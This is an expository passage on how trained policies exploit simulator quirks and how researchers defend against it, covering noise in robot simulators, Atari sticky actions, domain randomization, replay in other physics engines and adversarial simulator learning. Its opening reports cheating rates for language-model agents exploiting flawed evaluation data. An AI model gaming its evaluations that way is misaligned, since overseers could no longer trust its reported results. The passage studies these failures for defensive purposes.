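Similar tests exist for other kinds of policy. SimuGuard replays a robot's run with one simulator setting changed, and Helff and colleagues renamed the trains in their puzzles to expose rules that only listed the answers. Prasad and colleagues changed the harness in their study of AI agents that exploit flawed data. Moving from the developer's own harness to OpenCode raised GPT-5.4's cheating rate by 4.7 percentage points and lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's by 4.2. Neither change was statistically clear, so the cheating probably didn't depend on a quirk of one harness. But the plausible range for GPT-5.4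 ran from −3.8 to +13.2 points, so a sizable effect is still possible.

### Noise in robot simulators

Researchers who evolved robot controllers in the 1990s often added random noise to their simulators, hoping to mask the differences from reality. In *Noise and The Reality Gap* (1995), Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey tested this on the Khepera, a two-wheeled robot less than 6 centimeters across. They evolved controllers with no noise, with as much noise as they had measured on the real robot, and with twice that amount. They then ran the controllers on the robot and rated, out of 10, how closely its behavior matched the simulation.

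| Task | No noise | Measured noise | Double noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding obstacles | 6.2 | 8.0 | 6.8 |
| Finding a light | 5.6 | 7.8 | 5.4 |

Each figure averages only five evolutionary runs, and the ratings were subjective, but individual controllers show why both extremes caused trouble. One controller evolved without noise learned to circle the room by making exact 90-degree turns. The real robot never turned exactly 90 degrees, and it ran into things because its controller ignored the sensors on one side.

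With double noise, one controller found the light almost perfectly in simulation but was useless on the robot. When it faced the light, both sensor readings were slightly too low to drive the wheels. In simulation, the extra noise occasionally pushed both readings high enough to move the robot forward, but the real robot mostly jittered from side to side.

The extra noise had become a convention that the controller could exploit, because it was there in every trial. Jakobi (1997), in *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis*, therefore recommends varying the simulator between trials, including the amount of noise. The method has three steps:

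1. Choose the few real interactions that the task requires, such as how the wheels respond to the motors, and model them.
2. Identify everything else in the simulator that a controller could use. Vary it so much between trials that a controller can succeed reliably only by ignoring it.
3. Vary the modeled interactions slightly between trials too, so that controllers can tolerate errors in the model.

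The second step deals with conventions directly. Jakobi observes that whatever a designer doesn't model leaves "gaps" in the simulator, which arbitrary values have to fill.

In one experiment, a Khepera robot drove down a corridor, passed a light on one side and had to turn toward that side at a T-junction. Jakobi's simulator had about 300 lines of code and modeled only a straight, endless corridor. At the junction, where that model was wrong, the simulator varied the sensor readings arbitrarily from trial to trial. The evolved controllers still worked very reliably on the real robot, which suggests that a simulator can be crude if the policy can't exploit the crude parts.

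### Sticky actions in Atari games

Atari hardware had no source of randomness, and neither does the standard software for training agents on Atari games. The same actions always lead to the same result, so an agent can score well by memorizing a sequence of moves without looking at the screen.

*Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) demonstrates this with an algorithm called the Brute, which records the action sequences it has tried and repeats the best one, occasionally making random moves to look for improvements. In an earlier comparison, the Brute beat the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games.

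The remedy is *sticky actions*, which give the game a 25 percent chance at each step of repeating the agent's previous action instead of executing the new one. If a memorized sequence needs 20 changes of action to happen exactly on time, the chance that they all do is 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3 percent. The table shows average scores for the Brute and for DQN, a learning algorithm that chooses its actions based on what is on the screen.

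| Game | Brute, normal | Brute, sticky | DQN, normal | DQN, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

The Brute looked better than DQN at Asterix and Space Invaders without sticky actions, but adding them cut its scores by about 90 percent or more and hardly changed DQN's.

An older method varies only the start of each game, by having the player do nothing for a random number of steps. If there can be 0 to 30 idle steps, an agent could in principle memorize 31 sequences and recognize which one it needs. The Q*bert policy still triggered its bug some of the time with random starts.

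*Dopamine* (2018), a research framework, turned sticky actions on by default. It reports that they usually lowered scores without changing which of two algorithms did better. *First return, then explore* (2020) notes that many papers still used random starts, and it tests its own agent with both random starts and sticky actions. According to *STORI* (2025), the current Atari software still offers sticky actions as a setting. *STORI* adds other kinds of randomness, including rules that change over time.

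The 25 percent rate is also a convention, and an agent that always trains at this rate can adapt to it, as the Khepera adapted to double noise. Testing the agent at several rates would show whether it has adapted to this one.

### Domain randomization today

In robotics, this approach is now usually called *domain randomization*. *Developing AI Agents with Simulated Data* (2026) calls it widely adopted and distinguishes visual randomization, which varies features such as lighting and textures, from dynamics randomization, which varies physical properties such as mass and friction.

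Morgenstein, Masetty and colleagues (2026) write in *Too Much of a Good Thing* that heavy randomization has fallen out of use because it makes policies too cautious, and that teams now put more effort into measuring a robot's properties. Other methods use data from the real robot to adjust the randomization during training. *Dual Variational Autoencoders for Efficient Sim-to-Real Transfer in Low-Cost Robotic Navigation* (2026) says that policies trained without such data tend to do worse on the real robot.

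Some robots need no randomization. Lupu and colleagues trained policies for their real version of the Ant without it, and every policy they tested on the robot walked in the right direction. But the policy that performed best in simulation ranked sixth on the robot, so performance in simulation was a poor basis for choosing which policy to use.

Ordinary dynamics randomization also doesn't change most conventions. Varying a can's mass, for example, doesn't affect the engine's rule for separating the can from a basket. *PolySim* (2025) also varies the engine by training one policy in several physics engines at once. It reports that this made a humanoid robot's movements more accurate when the policy was moved to another simulator, and that the policy also worked on the real robot without further training.

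### Replaying a policy in another engine

A less demanding option is to train in one engine and test in others. In *Around the World*, Flores Alvarez, Lintu and Hong (2026) did this with a 270-gram four-legged robot that can walk upright or upside down. They trained its policy in Isaac Gym, then ran it without further training in MuJoCo and Isaac Lab, using the same measured motor properties in all three.

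A policy can fail in a new engine just because the engine lists the joints in a different order or measures angles differently. To check for this, the researchers fed the same recorded movements into the code that prepares the policy's inputs for each engine. The resulting inputs matched to the precision of the number format, so any remaining difference had to come from elsewhere.

The replay exposed a severe failure in Isaac Gym when the controller commanded the motors by torque. The robot's lower legs weigh about 1 gram each. Isaac Gym held each torque constant over several internal calculations within a 2-millisecond step, which affected contact with the ground differently from MuJoCo's single 1-millisecond steps. The researchers found this before they used the real robot, and they switched to commanding joint positions. The engines differed in both step length and contact method, so the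 comparison doesn't show which mattered more.

On the robot, the final policy resumed walking after 24 of 30 drops and throws. It also walked on hexagonal, square and spiked feet, although training had included only round and cylindrical ones. The researchers point out that they didn't test the robot with a policy trained on a single foot shape, so they can't say how much the variety helped.

A test in a second engine also needs the right metric. In Singh's audit of learned simulators, policies from the two most damaged simulators never fell in MuJoCo, because they stood still and followed none of the commands. Those simulators ranked third and fourth of nine by total reward.

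### Restricting what a policy can command

A designer who knows where a simulator is reliable can also restrict the policy to those conditions. Maloney, Ramchandani and colleagues (2026), in *All You Need Is Low Fidelity*, did this with a soft robotic fish that swims by bending its tail. Their fast fluid model calculates the force on the tail from the tail's current speed alone, so it leaves out the swirls in real water that affect later strokes.

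In the model, thrust depends on the square of the tail's speed, which is proportional to

size of the stroke × strokes per second

In the fluid model, a 20-degree stroke once a second produces the same thrust as a 2-degree flutter ten times a second. A policy that controlled the motor directly learned to flutter, although the researchers had checked the model only between 1 and 4 strokes per second.

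The researchers had the policy choose the size, frequency and direction of a smooth, repeating stroke, and they capped the frequency so that it could no longer flutter, however much the simulator would have rewarded it. Limiting the motor's speed wouldn't have helped, because the policy could have reached the same speed with smaller, more frequent movements. A similar frequency limit might have stopped Karl Sims's evolved swimmers from reaching impossible speeds by twitching.

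The researchers compared the methods by measuring how much of the tail's motion (the power in its velocity) fell below 4 cycles per second. In simulation, the share was 97 percent for the restricted policy and 44 percent for the unrestricted one. Smoothing the unrestricted policy's commands raised its share to 93 percent while the fish swam forward, but only to 68 percent when it reversed.

In an outdoor pool, the restricted policy came within 5 centimeters of 11 of 22 fixed targets. When the researchers disturbed the fish or the water, it came that close to 5 of 8. It did so despite a mistake that had raised the maximum frequency from 4 to 6. The researchers never ran an unrestricted policy on the fish, so the pool tests show that the restricted policy can work, but not that fluttering would have failed. The simulated comparison wasn't controlled either, because the policies had trained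 with different fluid and motor models.

The restriction also limits the fish, which missed all four targets in one region to the side and rear because the stroke generator couldn't turn it tightly enough.

### Searching for the policy that a simulator gets most wrong

All these methods need someone to decide what to vary, compare or restrict. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, give part of that job to an adversary. They treat the training of a learned simulator as a game between two players:

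minimize over simulators M̂ the maximum over policies π of |V(π, M) − V(π, M̂)|

Here M is the real system, and V is the average return that a policy earns in the real system or in the simulator. The adversary looks for the policy whose real and simulated returns differ most, and the other player changes the simulator to reduce that difference. Ordinary training reduces the average prediction error, which can be small even if the simulator is badly wrong in one place that a policy can visit repeatedly.

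Searching through every policy is impractical, so the method works in a loop:

1. A neural network called the critic compares real and simulated outcomes and estimates how wrong the simulator is in each situation.
2. The adversary acts in the real system and earns a reward equal to that error. It learns to go where the simulator is least accurate.
3. The simulator trains on the data that the adversary collected, and the loop begins again.

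Dann and colleagues prove a limit on how misleading the simulator can be. For every policy,

|V(π, M) − V(π, M̂)| ≤ γLE

E is the largest total error any policy can accumulate, with later errors discounted by γ. L limits how much a policy's expected return can change when the state changes slightly. If γ is 0.99, L is 2 and E is 0.5, no policy's simulated return can be wrong by more than 0.99.

The guarantee depends on finding the true maximum, and a weak adversary would underestimate E. A related guarantee replaces E with the average error on the training data, multiplied by a number κ. If some policy visits a situation 50 times as often as it appears in the data, κ is at least 50. If the data never includes that situation, there is no guarantee.

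In five simulated control tasks, the method reduced prediction errors by a factor of 1.55 to 2.2 in difficult situations, such as contact with the ground. In one task, the average error rose because the simulator became less accurate in easy situations.

Dann and colleagues also trained new policies entirely inside the learned simulators. Policies trained in simulators built with their method came close to the best possible performance in all four test tasks, while policies trained in an ordinary learned simulator failed in three. The "real" system in these tests was a simulator, MuJoCo, so MuJoCo's own conventions would count as correct in an adversary's search. With a physical robot, the adversary would also have to put it in the situations that the simulator predicts worst, which might be dangerous or expensive.

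### What to vary, and how much

Designers can vary only the conventions they have noticed. Jakobi considered finding these conventions the hardest part of the method, because many are accidents of how someone wrote the simulator. Switching to a different engine helps because it also changes conventions nobody has listed.

Isaac Gym and Isaac Lab both use PhysX, so a mistake in PhysX's contact code could affect both. MuJoCo was therefore the only independent check in the quadruped study. Even separately written programs can fail together, as the two Lean proof checkers did, so agreement between simulators doesn't prove that either is right.

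The designer must also choose how much variation to use. Jakobi suggests basing the amount on how inaccurate the designer believes the simulator to be, and warns that with too much variation, no successful controller will evolve. About 25 years later, Carvalho and Nolfi (2022) wrote in *The Role of Morphological Variation in Evolutionary Robotics* that researchers still lacked methods for choosing suitable ranges of variation.

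Too much realism can also make learning harder. Morgenstein and colleagues explain this using large humanoid robots, which need stiff motor control to hold themselves up. If a robot is scaled up c times in every direction, the required stiffness grows by a factor of c⁴, but the available motor torque grows only by a factor of c³. Early in training, a policy tries random joint positions. On a large robot with realistic settings, these positions quickly push the motors to their limits, and the policy learns little.

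Their solution is to learn the movement in an easy simulator first. For Apollo, a humanoid robot made by Apptronik, they used a version of Isaac Lab with weak motor control and no joint friction, delays or torque limits. A second network learned to predict the robot's next pose. They then trained a new policy to reproduce the predicted poses in a carefully tested MuJoCo model, and ran that policy on the real robot without further training.

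This should also filter out some exploits, because the new policy can't copy a movement that works only under the first simulator's conventions, though it can still exploit MuJoCo's conventions. The paper describes one robot and doesn't compare the new policy with one trained in MuJoCo from the start, so it doesn't show how much the easier simulator helped.
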